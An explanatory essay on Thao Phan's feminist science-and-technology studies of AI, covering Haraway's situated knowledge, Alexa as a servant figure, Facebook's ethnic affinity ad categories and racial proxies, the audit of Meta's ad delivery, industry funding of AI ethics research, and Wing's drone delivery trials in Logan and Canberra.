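# Thao Phan's feminist approach to algorithmic culture and AI

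## Feminist science studies and the questions Phan asks about AI

Thao Phan is a sociologist and lecturer at the Australian National University (ANU) who studies how AI systems help to produce categories such as gender, race, class and nation. Her field is feminist science and technology studies (feminist STS), whose researchers treat science and technology as social products and ask how they shape gender, race and power. She received her doctorate, on gender and AI, from the University of Melbourne in October 2020. According to ANU, she was a research fellow at Monash University in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) from May 2021 to August 2024. In 2025 she won the Max Crawford Medal, an Australian award for early-career humanities scholars, as the ADM+S Centre reported in *Dr Thao Phan wins 2025 Max Crawford Medal* (2025). Her project on automated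 advertising with the media researchers Nicholas Carah and Mark Andrejevic runs from December 2025 to November 2028. The team wants to learn how platforms track and classify Australians, and whether the platforms' models discriminate by race, gender, age or class, according to the University of Queensland's *The Australian experience of automated advertising on digital platforms*.

All of this work concerns what Phan calls algorithmic culture, meaning social life in which automated systems sort people, rank content and shape what people see. In *5 Questions with Thao Phan*, an interview with the Australian magazine Liminal, she introduced feminist STS by explaining that its researchers ask what counts as scientific knowledge and why, who has authority in the communities that make it and who does not, and what part science and technology play in constituting gender, race, ability, class and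 nation.

The questions about knowledge and authority are easy to apply to AI. Most people treat a company's published test score for its speech-recognition software as knowledge about the software, but treat a customer's complaint that it never understands her mother as an anecdote. A researcher in feminist STS asks how the score came to rank above the complaint and who gains from that ranking.

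Phan uses "constituting" to mean that technology helps make the categories of women and men. This is a stronger claim than that technology can affect women and men differently, which few people dispute. For example, an official form with two boxes for sex records everyone who fills it in as one of two kinds of person, so later readers of the records find only two kinds. Phan told ANU Reporter that technologies are "social things", meaning that particular people make them at particular times and in particular places.

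### Haraway on seeing from somewhere

These questions raise the worry that if scientific knowledge is a social product, none of it may be true. Phan sends newcomers to the work of Donna Haraway, a historian of science who had the same worry about her own side. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) recalled that she and other feminists had adopted the strongest available argument for the social construction of facts because it let them contest hostile science. They then found that it could be used against any claim. If every claim is only a move in a power game, so is a feminist claim about women's bodies or wages, and there is little reason to learn physics. Haraway wanted to admit that history shapes every knower and still keep a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

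Haraway uses eyesight to make her argument about knowledge. All seeing takes place in a body or through an instrument. A dog has few retinal cells for colour and a huge sensory area for smell, so it perceives a different world from its owner on the same walk. A space probe sends back digital signals, which technicians assemble into colour photographs of planets. Haraway calls presenting knowledge as a view from nowhere a "god trick". She argues that this is false, because the knowledge came from a position that nobody mentioned, and irresponsible, in the literal sense that readers cannot hold anyone to account for the claims.

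Haraway rejects relativism, the idea that all views are equally good, as firmly as she rejects the view from nowhere. She calls relativism the "perfect mirror twin" of the view from nowhere, since a relativist also speaks from no particular position and has nothing to answer for.

Haraway defends situated knowledge, which is partial knowledge whose makers state the position they work from. She claims that only this kind of knowledge can be objective, because a reader who knows which instrument a researcher used, on whom and for what purpose can look for what the instrument missed and combine the result with results from elsewhere. She also prefers the views of people with little power, because they are less likely to deny that knowledge involves interpretation. But she cautions that such views are not "innocent", that seeing from below takes skill, and that membership of an oppressed group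 does not by itself produce knowledge.

The argument is strongest on checking, because undeclared choices do make a description harder to correct, and many working scientists would agree. The preference for views from below is less secure. Haraway writes only that they "seem to promise" better accounts, and whether they do has to be checked case by case. People who live with a system's mistakes often know things that its builders don't, but they can also be wrong about what causes them.

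### What an accuracy score leaves out

Lucy Suchman, who spent years around technology research and development, applied this line of thought to the design of computers. *Agencies in Technology Design* describes feminist researchers as turning from abstracted knowledge to what particular people know in particular situations, and as displacing the "universal human cognizer", a generic thinking person. The criticism of AI therefore has two targets, abstraction and universalism. Abstraction means describing people or problems by a few general features and leaving out their history and setting. Universalism means assuming that one description, standard or interest holds for all people, whatever their position.

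An invented example shows both. A company tests speech-recognition software on 1,000 recordings and reports an accuracy of 93.4%. Of these recordings, 900 come from speakers whose accent is common in the data from which the software learned. The software gets 36 of them wrong, an error rate of 4%. The remaining 100 come from speakers with a less common accent, and here it gets 30 wrong, or 30%. The overall error rate is each group's rate weighted by its share of the test:

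0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%

The reported accuracy depends mostly on the larger group. If only 20 of the 1,000 recordings had come from speakers with the less common accent, it would have risen to about 95.5%, even though the software would have worked no better for anyone.

The single figure is universalist because the company offers it as the quality of the software for whoever happens to speak. It is also a small god trick, because a customer reading the score cannot tell how the speakers were chosen. Publishing the two error rates separately fixes much of this, but the rates are still abstractions that count a wrong word in a shopping list the same as a wrong word in an immigration interview. Somebody also has to name the groups, and if the names are "accented" and "unaccented", one way of speaking becomes the standard from which all others depart. Haraway calls the group treated as the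 standard the "unmarked" category.

Abstraction can still be useful. Suchman retells a study by Charles Goodwin of archaeologists who wet a trowel of dirt and hold it behind holes in a chart of standard colours. The dirt never quite matches the chart, and judging its colour takes a trained eye. The archaeologists still use the chart because their profession needs a common way to record colour. The criticism applies when people forget the work and judgement behind a colour code and treat the code as if it were the dirt.

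Phan took up speech recognition late, and she told Liminal that it changed how she thinks about AI. Her earlier work used the methods of cultural studies to examine the front end of such products, including their interfaces, marketing and reviews. Those methods fail at the back end, where a statistical model turns sound into text. To a person, "cat" means a furry animal. As Phan describes it, the model has only a syllable count, a place in the sentence, a match with certain sounds and a degree of confidence. She was speaking of speech-to-text software, and whether the description fits today's large language models is a separate dispute. She urged scholars of race to engage more with how models work. The advice also applies to anyone tempted to go straight from Haraway to a verdict on a particular system, because Haraway gives reasons to look for undeclared choices, but finding them in a model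 takes technical work.

### Gender in the making

Phan thinks the usual account of gender "bias" in AI, in which gender exists in society, enters the data and then appears in the results, leaves out half of what happens. In her doctoral thesis, *Figures-in-the-making* (2019), she complained that researchers on AI rarely take gender as a topic and at best reduce it to "counting gendered bodies". They ask whether women are present, how products represent them and how systems affect their lives, but they don't examine gender itself.

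She returned to the theme in November 2023 in the Hancock Lecture, a public lecture that the Australian Academy of the Humanities invites younger scholars to give. According to the Academy's *Artificial figures* (2023), she argued that people make gender as they make AI, and that it does not arrive "already made". Her examples included Alan Turing and the Turing test, Apple's Siri and the Amazon Echo.

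Gender and technology influence each other. Designers use gender to make unfamiliar machines intelligible. A talking cylinder in the kitchen is odd, but people already know how to address it if it has the voice of a helpful woman. Its owners then live with a form of feminine help that has no body, wage or bad moods, which adds to existing ideas about what women are like. The Turing test is an older case. Turing's 1950 proposal started from a parlour game in which players could imitate gender and a questioner tried to tell a man from a woman by their written answers. He then put a machine in the man's place.

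Feminist science studies scholars use the term "figuration" for the way people give a technology a recognisable social character, such as a servant, through voice, design and advertising. The idea owes much to Haraway. By the 1980s the cyborg was an icon of military and masculine projects, and she asked what else it could stand for. Suchman applied the idea to humanlike machines in *Figuring the Human in AI and Robotics* (2012), arguing that engineers who imitate humans reveal what they assume a human is. Phan uses the term similarly in her study of Alexa, *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness* (2019).

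It is less certain how far the machines change gender in return. A cultural history of Siri or the Turing test can show which ideas of gender the designers drew on and what they did with them, but somebody would have to follow users over time to show that they came away with different ideas. Phan's thesis is more secure where software assigns the category itself. When Facebook infers a user's race from a proxy, meaning a recorded trait such as language use that stands in for an unrecorded one, it creates a particular grouping of people that did not exist before.

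### Fairness research and the need for general measures

Fairness research, the main technical response to discrimination by AI, takes a set of groups as given, often from the law or a census, and measures some outcome for each. In the invented speech test, the outcome is the error rate, which is 4% for one group and 30% for the other. The researcher then changes the training data, the model or the decision threshold until the gap falls below an agreed limit. The group label is an input to this procedure, whereas Phan treats it as something the system and its makers produce, so she asks where it came from and what effects it will have. Her remark about counting bodies was aimed at studies of gender in AI, and applying it to fairness research requires a small inference. The two approaches also overlap, since some fairness researchers question their own categories.

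The two approaches can disagree about what counts as an improvement. If the company cuts the 30% error rate to 4%, the problem is gone by the fairness researcher's measure. But Phan points out in the Liminal interview that government agencies use markers such as language, search terms and social networks to judge how "foreign" or threatening a person is. Software that understands people perfectly may leave those judged this way worse off than software that doesn't.

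Asked whether a more diverse technology sector would build better systems, Phan answered "No. lol." and argued, following the theorist Sara Ahmed, that organisations use diversity to gain value and legitimacy while leaving their structures alone. Her argument concerns the purpose of diversity schemes and leaves open whether mixed teams make fewer errors, which could be measured. She is less dismissive of diversity work than her answer suggests. In the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Science & technology studies scholar Dr Thao Phan wins 2025 Max Crawford Medal* (2025), she described her own work as "deeply linked" to diversity initiatives and called the attacks on such research in the United States frightening.

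The main objection to these ideas is practical. A regulator choosing between two systems needs to score both on the same scale. A person who alleges discrimination usually has to show that members of some group fared worse than others, which requires a definition of the group stable enough to count its members. If categories are always in the making, a company's lawyers can ask who exactly suffered the discrimination. They can also dismiss the claimant's statistics as one more point of view if all knowledge is partial.

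Haraway anticipated this danger, and feminist STS can draw its reply largely from her. She asked for "enforceable, reliable accounts of things" that could not be reduced to power moves. She did not object to translation between different people's knowledge, or even to the search for universality, which she called reductionism only when one language must be the standard for every translation. She also thought scholars could challenge a distinction such as sex and gender and still use it where it was useful. On this view, a common measure is legitimate as long as its makers say who chose the groups, what they counted as an error and how the people measured can object. The 4% and 30% figures meet these conditions far better than the 93.4% figure.

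Phan's own programme depends on some such reply, because it also involves counting. She told ANU Reporter that nobody yet has a clear picture of how algorithmic targeting discriminates in Australia, because platforms make the question hard to investigate. Her team therefore asks Australians to donate their social media data so that it can see which advertisements reach whom. The Australian Research Council's *Model minorities* grant, worth A$523,302, funds her from January 2026 to December 2028 to document the racial targeting and classification of marginalised groups. The first phase of an earlier effort by Carah, Andrejevic and others had 1,909 participants and gathered 328,107 different Facebook advertisements, according to the ADM+S Centre's *The Australian Ad Observatory*. People who volunteer their data are unlikely to be typical of the country, so anyone who quotes a rate from such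 a collection should say whose feeds it came from. To find out whether advertisements differ by race, the researchers will also have to sort the donors into racial categories that they choose and have to defend.

The reply leaves open how to settle disagreements, though. Two groups that are both open about where they stand might want different measures. One might want equal error rates, while the other wants the software kept out of immigration interviews altogether. Haraway describes rational knowledge as a "power-sensitive conversation" but offers no rule for ending it. A court or a regulator has to end it, usually with a number and a threshold.

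## Evidence from products and documents: Alexa and Facebook's ethnic categories

Amazon unveiled the Echo, a black cylindrical speaker with always-on microphones and a voice assistant called Alexa, in November 2014. Amazon kept recordings of what people said to it unless users deleted them manually. In *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness*, Phan used commercials, customer reviews on Amazon and reviews by technology commentators to work out what sort of character Alexa was.

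### Servant or housewife

Most scholars who had written about gender and digital assistants saw the assistant as a housewife. In *Alexa, Alert Me When the Revolution Comes*, Schiller and McMahon (2019) drew on Marxist feminist work about the labour that keeps a household running. They argued that devices like Alexa make this labour visible as labour but also reproduce its divisions of gender and race. Moran, in a later article summarised by the National Communication Association, treats the assistants' work as feminised because homemaking and caretaking traditionally fell to women.

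Phan thinks Alexa is modelled on the domestic servant rather than the housewife. In her account, the relationship between the Echo and its owner repeats the one between servant and master in American homes of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A housewife belongs to the family and can complain that she does all the chores, a complaint on which feminists have built a politics, whereas a servant takes orders in somebody else's home and can lose her job for complaining.

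Phan's reading of Alexa as a servant also centres on race and class. By the 1920s Black women formed a permanent pool of servants across the United States, and early American media mostly portrayed servants as contented Black "mammies". Alexa, by contrast, sounds to Phan like an educated white woman who grew up speaking English. She objects that this voice separates domestic service from its history and politics, so buyers get a servant without being reminded who used to do the work.

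Phan concludes that the servant image misstates who has power over whom. It presents the owner as in charge, since the owner speaks and the device obeys, but the company that keeps the recordings learns much more about the household than the household learns about the company. She argues that the image makes it harder to contend with surveillance and with digital labour, the value that people create for a company by using its products.

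The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't depend on reading Alexa as a servant. Amazon would hold the same recordings if everyone thought of Alexa as a housewife or a radio. The second half is about how the image affects people's thinking, which commercials can't establish. Some early reviewers were suspicious of the Echo despite the image, and one called it a Trojan horse for corporate America.

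Commercials show what Amazon's marketers hoped would sell, and customer reviews come from buyers who cared enough to write. Neither shows how families talk to the device day to day, or whether their children become ruder to people. The choice of commercials also affects the interpretation. *Alexa's Body* describes "Morning Ritual", which Amazon aimed at blind and partially sighted people and which features a woman with a guide dog. A scholar who started with that commercial might think of a carer or a guide before a servant. Lingel and Crawford (2020), in *Alexa, Tell Me about Your Mother*, turned to the history of the secretary.

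These readings can all be partly right, because a product can borrow from several figures at once. To show that the servant is the main one, a researcher would have to show a random sample of Amazon's commercials to several viewers who don't know the hypothesis. If they mostly picked the servant and mostly agreed with each other, Phan's case for the servant over the housewife would be much stronger.

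The study also describes Alexa as it was in the 2010s. In September 2019 Amazon introduced a voice for the assistant by the actor Samuel L. Jackson, who does not sound like an educated white woman. The argument about Alexa as a servant could still hold after that change, but applying the study to the Alexa on sale in 2026 would first require checking its current voices and commercials.

### From meaning to statistics

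The Alexa study deals only with the front end, where the methods of cultural studies work. Phan became interested in the back end, where those methods fail, through an art project. She told Liminal that the team behind a programme called Machine Listening invited her to experiment with a tool that transcribes recordings and lets its user search and recombine fragments of speech.

Data about people's tastes raises the same difficulty as speech. Suppose a Facebook user follows the rap group N.W.A. In a statistical model, that may be a 1 in a column of ones and zeros. The 1 matters only because people who have it also tend to behave in certain other ways, such as clicking on a particular advertisement. To learn how much weight the column carries, a researcher has to vary the inputs and measure the outputs rather than rely on interpretation.

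Phan thinks this is a special problem for the study of race, which scholars have mostly approached as something people see. A model can infer race from language, interests and an internet address without using a person's appearance. She also distinguishes two reasons why outsiders can't inspect such models. Some are trade secrets, like Google's system for ranking pages. Others find patterns that no human could perceive. A court could order a company to open its files, but that would only deal with the secrecy.

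### Facebook's affinity labels

Phan and Scott Wark's *What personalisation can do for you!* (2021) examines a back-end system, the "ethnic affinity" categories that Facebook offered to advertisers in the United States between 2016 and 2020. The three categories were African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. Facebook used software to assign them based on what users liked, whom they interacted with and how they used the site, rather than asking users for their race.

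Facebook insisted that the scheme was based on "affinity, not ethnicity". A spokesperson told the magazine Ars Technica that the African American label meant only that a person liked African American content, and that Facebook could not tell advertisers that the person was Black. Phan and Wark see two substitutions, in which "ethnicity" replaced the more contested word "race" and "affinity" turned a statement about who people are into one about what they like. A company with no data on race could then deny that it was profiling anyone by race.

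In 2016 two reporters at the news organisation ProPublica cast doubt on the denial by showing that an advertiser could aim an ad at people looking for a house and exclude everyone with any of the three affinities. US law has banned racial discrimination in housing since 1968. Facebook blamed advertisers for misusing its platform and promised to disable the categories for housing, job and credit ads. A year later ProPublica got another discriminatory housing ad past its checks. Washington state sued. In 2018 Facebook removed 5,000 other targeting options but denied that lawsuits were the reason. In 2019 it settled with civil rights organisations and stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode.

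On 11 August 2020, Facebook announced the end of the affinity categories, which by then it called "multicultural". It described this as removing options that few advertisers used, and encouraged advertisers to target by language or culture instead. Phan and Wark think this advice shows that much of the same sorting could continue through language.

ProPublica's test ads proved that exclusion was possible and that Facebook's safeguards failed. They don't show how many landlords excluded people this way, and neither do the press releases, tutorials and news reports that Phan and Wark use.

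Phan and Wark's other main example is a marketing campaign that used the labels and that Facebook itself promoted. Universal Pictures showed people different trailers for *Straight Outta Compton*, a 2015 film about N.W.A., depending on their affinity label. Facebook must therefore have had some version of the labels before 2016. Phan and Wark watched two trailers on YouTube. The one for the "general population" calls N.W.A. the world's most dangerous group and dwells on guns and clashes with police. The one for African Americans locates the danger in the place where the musicians lived, and refers to the police beating of Rodney King and the riots that followed. Phan and Wark argue that the first sells white audiences a stereotype of violent Black men, while the second sells Black resistance back to Black audiences.

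The contrast is striking, but their own notes identify the first video as Universal's global trailer and the second as its "red band" trailer, the American label for trailers with adult content. The rating could explain at least one difference that they attribute to race, the absence of an obscene chant against the police. Universal also used "general population" to mean everyone who was neither African American nor Hispanic, a larger group than white people.

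### Race as a by-product of sorting

In *Racial formations as data formations*, Phan and Wark (2021) argue that "African American affinity" is a new kind of category rather than a bad measurement of an existing one. They borrow the term "racial formations" from Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who used it for the way societies create and change racial categories. In Phan and Wark's account, software sorts people by behaviour, and race emerges as a by-product.

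The argument starts from Paul Gilroy, a scholar who made a provocative case in the 1990s for giving up the concept of race. One of his reasons was that all bodies are the same at the scale of an MRI scan. In a 2021 blog post of the same title, Phan and Wark do not endorse this proposal, because old forms of racism persist. They keep Gilroy's premise that race depends on the techniques people use to represent it, and add that large-scale data processing is a "post-visual" technique whose effects nobody can see.

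They follow the media scholar Wendy Chun in asking what race does, as one would ask about a tool, rather than what it is. This is the more useful of the two ideas they borrow because it directly addresses Facebook's defence. If a landlord can use a label to keep Black tenants from seeing an ad, the label functions as race, whatever the company calls it.

US courts had a similar problem in the 1920s with Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who applied for citizenship when the law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African descent. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, recounts how judges considered his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace in deciding whether he was white, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. Officials were inferring race from other traits long before Facebook, so Phan and Wark are right to call machine learning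 a novel step in an old history. But Thind at least knew what the judges had decided about him. In the Liminal interview, Phan worries that people can't resist a category if they don't know they are in it, especially when software may revise it with every click.

### How a proxy works

Phan and Wark (2024), in *Race, by Proxy*, later described racism in algorithmic culture as "a problem of proxies". An invented example shows how much a proxy can reveal. A platform has 4,000 users, of whom 400, or 10%, belong to some group. The platform doesn't record membership, but it does record whether a user follows a certain singer. Of the members, 60% follow her, which makes 240 people. Of the 3,600 others, only 5% do, which makes 180. The probability that a follower belongs to the group is therefore

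240 ÷ (240 + 180) = 57%

Now add a second signal, such as reading a certain newspaper, with the same rates. Assume that the signals are independent within each group, so that a member who follows the singer is no more likely than any other member to read the newspaper. Then 60% of the 240 members have both signals, which is 144 people, but only 5% of the 180 others do, which is 9. The probability rises to

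144 ÷ (144 + 9) = 94%

Two weak hints have combined into a strong guess. Real signals usually overlap, so the second one adds less than it does here. If everyone who followed the singer also read the newspaper, knowing that someone read the newspaper would add nothing. The two hints together also identify only 144 of the 400 members.

The example shows that targeting by "affinity, not ethnicity" can still discriminate by ethnicity. If a landlord excludes everyone who follows the singer, the ad is hidden from 60% of the group and 5% of everybody else. A member is then 12 times as likely as a non-member to be excluded, even though the landlord doesn't know who is a member. Facebook could still truthfully say that the label doesn't establish anyone's ethnicity, because 43% of the people who carry this one signal are not members.

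Real proxies can be much stronger. Phan and Wark cite a 2018 study by Till Speicher and colleagues, which found that 98% of the users interested in one newspaper also had Facebook's Hispanic affinity label. That figure measures agreement with Facebook's guess, not with how those users would describe themselves.

A platform can't delete every proxy for race, because there is no settled definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that a person's online purchases may track race more closely than obvious proxies such as postcode and income. Someone has to judge how strong a link is too strong, because statistics can't be used to settle that.

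### Sorting people and wronging them

Phan and Wark's strongest claim is that discrimination is the "very condition of possibility" of personalisation rather than an accident of it. They point out that "discriminate" can mean either telling things apart or segregating people. They add that a platform can only personalise a service by comparing each user with others, so it has to put people into groups.

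This argument works for discrimination in the sense of telling people apart, since a service that couldn't do that would show everyone the same thing. To cover discrimination in the sense of treating people wrongly, it needs two more premises, namely that the groups follow racial lines and that the difference in treatment wrongs someone. A platform that shows cake recipes to people who like cake discriminates between its users but wrongs nobody. Yet Phan and Wark go on to write that racial discrimination is "what personalisation is designed to do". Their argument therefore moves from sorting people to treating them wrongly, even though they have told the reader about both meanings.

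A weaker claim still holds, that in a society where race affects where people live, what they earn and what they read, software that sorts people by behaviour will often also sort them by race unless somebody prevents it. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, give reasons to expect this in ad delivery, the stage when a platform decides who in the advertiser's chosen audience sees the ad. The platform favours people it predicts will respond, some groups cost more to reach because many advertisers compete for them, and groups differ in how often they engage with ads. These causes can operate even if the advertiser is not prejudiced and the platform has no explicitly ethnic categories.

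### What an audit of Meta adds

An experiment can test the weaker claim. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to reduce racial and gender skew in the delivery of housing ads. Its software now compares the audience an ad is reaching with the eligible audience, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without this correction to check whether it works.

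The researchers used six ads, including ones for a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance. To switch the correction on, they declared an ad to be about housing. They built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, which list race and gender, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that a viewer's location revealed it. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. With three repetitions per ad for race and three for gender, there were 36 pairs.

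The measure of skew, which Meta calls variance, is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's views:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get 40% of the views and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. One in ten of all views would have to move from women to men for the split to match the eligible audience.

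The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the correction. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender skew was under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the correction.

These results support the weaker claim, with some reservations. The researchers chose ads that they expected to skew, so the result of 18 out of 18 can't be generalized to all of Meta's ads. They also had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience and estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads, which makes it less surprising that those ads came out close to the baseline. Skew is also not wrong in itself. If more Black women than white men see an ad for a hair product aimed at Black women, it is hard to say who has lost anything. Skew in college ads is more serious. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports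 that, in a test of ads for schools that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, delivery differed significantly by race for two of three pairs of schools.

The correction is also evidence against the stronger claim. Meta still personalises the delivery of housing ads, but with much less racial skew, so personalisation doesn't require as much skew as there was before. Meta reduced the skew by taking race into account. Its software doesn't use an individual's race when it adjusts a bid, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it did. Sorting by race makes treatment more equal here, which is hard to describe if the same word means both sorting people and wronging them.

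Imana and colleagues also found that the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both groups they compared saw less of it. When the researchers declared the same ad to be about jobs or credit, where Meta applies the correction voluntarily, the skew stayed above 10%.

Reading press releases could not have produced these numbers, but Phan's questions are useful for examining where an audit's categories come from. Meta still doesn't ask Americans for their race. It estimates race from surname and zip code, so the remedy for discrimination by proxy also relies on proxies. Meta then counts four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and "other". Asian Americans, who had their own label in Facebook's advertising scheme, are now part of "other". If Meta stopped showing them housing ads and gave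 their share to Native Americans, who are also in "other", the measured variance by race would not change. Imana and colleagues would not have detected this either, because they compared only Black and white users, the two largest racial groups in their voter data.

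## Evidence from institutions and test sites: AI ethics funding and drone delivery

Technology companies now supply much of the money for research on AI ethics, including research that audits companies like Meta. Phan studied this arrangement with Jake Goldenfein, Declan Kuch and Monique Mann. They published an article, "Economies of Virtue", in *Science as Culture* in 2021 and an anthology of the same name in 2022. In the anthology's introduction, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) ask what AI ethics does and whom it serves, and they argue that ethics has become a commodity.

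### How ethics becomes a commodity

When a company sponsors a conference, funds a doctoral scholarship or hires a critic, the researcher gets money, an audience and perhaps a career. The university gets outside income and can report that its work has "impact". The company gets a reputation for taking ethics seriously, which helps protect it from criticism that could hurt its profits, and it gives the field reasons to develop in directions that suit the company. In a summary of the book, Phan and colleagues also point to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A government that sees respected academics advising a company may be more willing to let it regulate itself.

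The editors' boldest claim is that ethics research keeps its value in this market only while it changes little, because companies withdraw money and status from research that threatens their business.

The editors also explain why researchers accept the money. Australia's main public grant for early-career scholars goes to about 17% of applicants, and universities press staff to find outside funding. The editors include themselves in this account. Their book grew out of a A$9,000 workshop grant from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, and they admit that having a topic as "eminently fundable" as AI ethics helped.

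Two chapters give firsthand evidence. Corinne Cath and Os Keyes draw on their own experiences of industry funding to argue that companies rarely dictate what researchers write, but do set the limits of acceptable criticism and influence whom researchers can work with. A student who knows that a sponsor pays for her colleagues' scholarships might drop an awkward question without being asked. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, describes ethics as "amicable criticism" that can help an institution enter business relationships.

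Firsthand accounts suit this subject because nobody records the questions students decided not to ask. But they can't show how common the pressure is, because researchers who took company money and never felt pressured had less reason to write for this book.

### Diversity schemes and the Gebru case

Phan applies the same logic to diversity schemes, which she believes organisations use to gain legitimacy. In the Liminal interview she adds that the schemes entrench rule by technical experts and their systems, which she sees as the real threat to marginalised people. One of her examples is the Women in AI awards, which Lockheed Martin sponsored. The company is the world's largest weapons manufacturer and had revenue of $65 billion in 2020. Phan says it doesn't matter who wins such an award, because the arms industry wins either way. She compares it with the Oscars, which she says the studio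 boss Louis B. Mayer set up to discourage film workers from forming unions.

The sponsorship shows that Lockheed Martin wanted its name next to the achievements of women in AI, but not that this made anyone view missiles more favourably or made the winners less willing to criticise the company. Phan says she would never begrudge anyone recognition and is "probably far too cynical" about these things.

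Her other example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Phan says Google held up the team as proof of its ethical and inclusive practice, then fired Gebru for raising concerns about the energy use of large language models. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, gave staff a different account. He said that a paper Gebru had co-written ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient, and that Google had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. Gebru said she had not resigned.

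On either account, the dispute began when Google objected to a paper its own ethics researcher had co-written about a technology central to its business. The editors cite the case to support their claim about what happens when ethics research threatens a company, and it fits that claim. But Gebru and her co-authors published the paper in 2021, and it became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, so if Google had hired her to absorb a critic, it failed.

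### Telling capture from influence

Other insiders and funded researchers have also exposed harms. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Gebru worked at Microsoft at the time, which made one of the three systems they tested. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, which Ochigame criticises. The editors concede that industry money has paid for "a great deal of high quality, independent scholarship".

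They could reply that companies tolerate findings like these because they can fix an error rate and still sell the product. That may be true, but if published criticism counts as evidence of a subtler capture, just as blocked criticism counts as evidence of capture, then nothing could count against the theory.

Influence, where money affects what researchers do, differs from capture, where they stop producing work that could seriously harm the funder's interests. Suppose that 30% of papers by company-funded researchers recommend binding regulation, compared with 50% of papers by everyone else. If the funded researchers' rate was also 50% before they got their grants, the funding probably changed what they wrote. If it was already 30%, the company chose people who agreed with it. The field would still shift toward the company's views in the second case, even though nobody changed their mind,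 because funded researchers can train more students and host more conferences.

Neither result would establish capture by itself, since 30% of the funded papers still contain a recommendation the company may not want. Establishing capture would also require knowing whether companies act on recommendations that require little change and block or ignore those that require more. The best evidence would be a list of every paper that a company's reviewers held back, with their reasons, which only the companies could provide.

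### Drone delivery in Canberra and Logan

Phan's research on drones studies people who live in a testbed, a place where a company tries out a technology among residents. The company is Wing, a drone delivery business owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Wing tested deliveries to rural homes near Canberra in 2017 and began a trial in the Canberra suburb of Bonython in July 2018, according to DroneXL (2024). In 2019 it launched a commercial service in Canberra and started in Logan, a Queensland city of about 380,000 people. Richardson, Goldenfein and Phan (2021) reported in *Privatising the sky* that Canberra and Logan were Wing's two biggest trial sites by October 2021.

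Phan and the film-maker Jeni Lee directed *AI in the Street: Drone Observatory*, a 13-minute documentary about Logan. Phan, Lee and colleagues explain in *Logan Observatory* that the team first asked people in the trial zones to send in photos, videos and anecdotes through a website. The team publicised the website through an article, radio interviews and local Facebook groups, then invited respondents to take part in the film.

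Maz, who runs a grocery shop with his brother Baz, is its central figure. Wing offered to deliver their groceries, and orders grew from a few loaves of bread a week to van loads, with three trips a day to Wing's depot. Then Wing dropped the small shops and signed up Coles, a supermarket chain, and DoorDash, a delivery platform. "We were just a guinea pig," Maz says. Colleen, an early customer, is proud of Logan's diversity and thinks it makes the place adaptable. Michael, who moved there in 2022, objects that nobody asked the residents, and would rather have better parks and public transport.

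Wing's description of Logan supports part of what Maz says. *Wing Drone Delivery*, a presentation by Raju (2026), one of the company's policy staff, lists Logan as a milestone because deliveries there passed 1,000 a day in 2022, "proving what's possible with residential drone delivery at scale". Wing has since turned to a larger market, and plans with Walmart to serve nearly 20 American metropolitan areas (sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*, 2026).

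Maz objects to how the test ended, not to the test itself, which brought him business. A ban on trials would have prevented those sales, but a contract with a notice period might have protected him.

The film can't show how many people in Logan share these views, because its participants were mostly people with something to say about drones. Wing's figures don't show it either. Wing's *Response to the Government's Aviation Green Paper*, written in reply to a 2023 consultation paper, cites a Virginia Tech survey in the United States in which 87% of respondents felt positive about drone delivery. Wing also wrote that noise complaints in Australia had not been "frequent or persistent".

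*Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) is about the campaign by Bonython Against Drones, a group formed by some of Bonython's residents. Anna Zenz and Julia Powles argue that Wing's expansion depended on the story that drones were coming anyway and people would get used to them. In their account, the residents and the public bodies that took up their complaints undermined that story. The campaign did not keep drones out of Canberra, where Wing still launched its commercial service in 2019. But it did show that residents of a testbed can affect the test, which is easy to forget if one thinks of them only as guinea pigs.

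### Convicts, bombs and groceries

In November 2025 Phan published an article that places the drone trials in a long history of testing in Australia, and she summarised the argument for a talk the following May. Phan (2026) writes in *Testing-in-the-wild* that Australia began as a colonial experiment, and that people have used that history ever since to justify experimenting on its land and inhabitants. She claims that Australians were useful as test subjects in the colonial period because they were "proxies for whiteness and Empire", whereas now the attraction is multiculturalism and ethnic diversity. The idea seems to be that white settlers could once stand in for the people of Britain, as a diverse suburb can now stand in for customers around the world.

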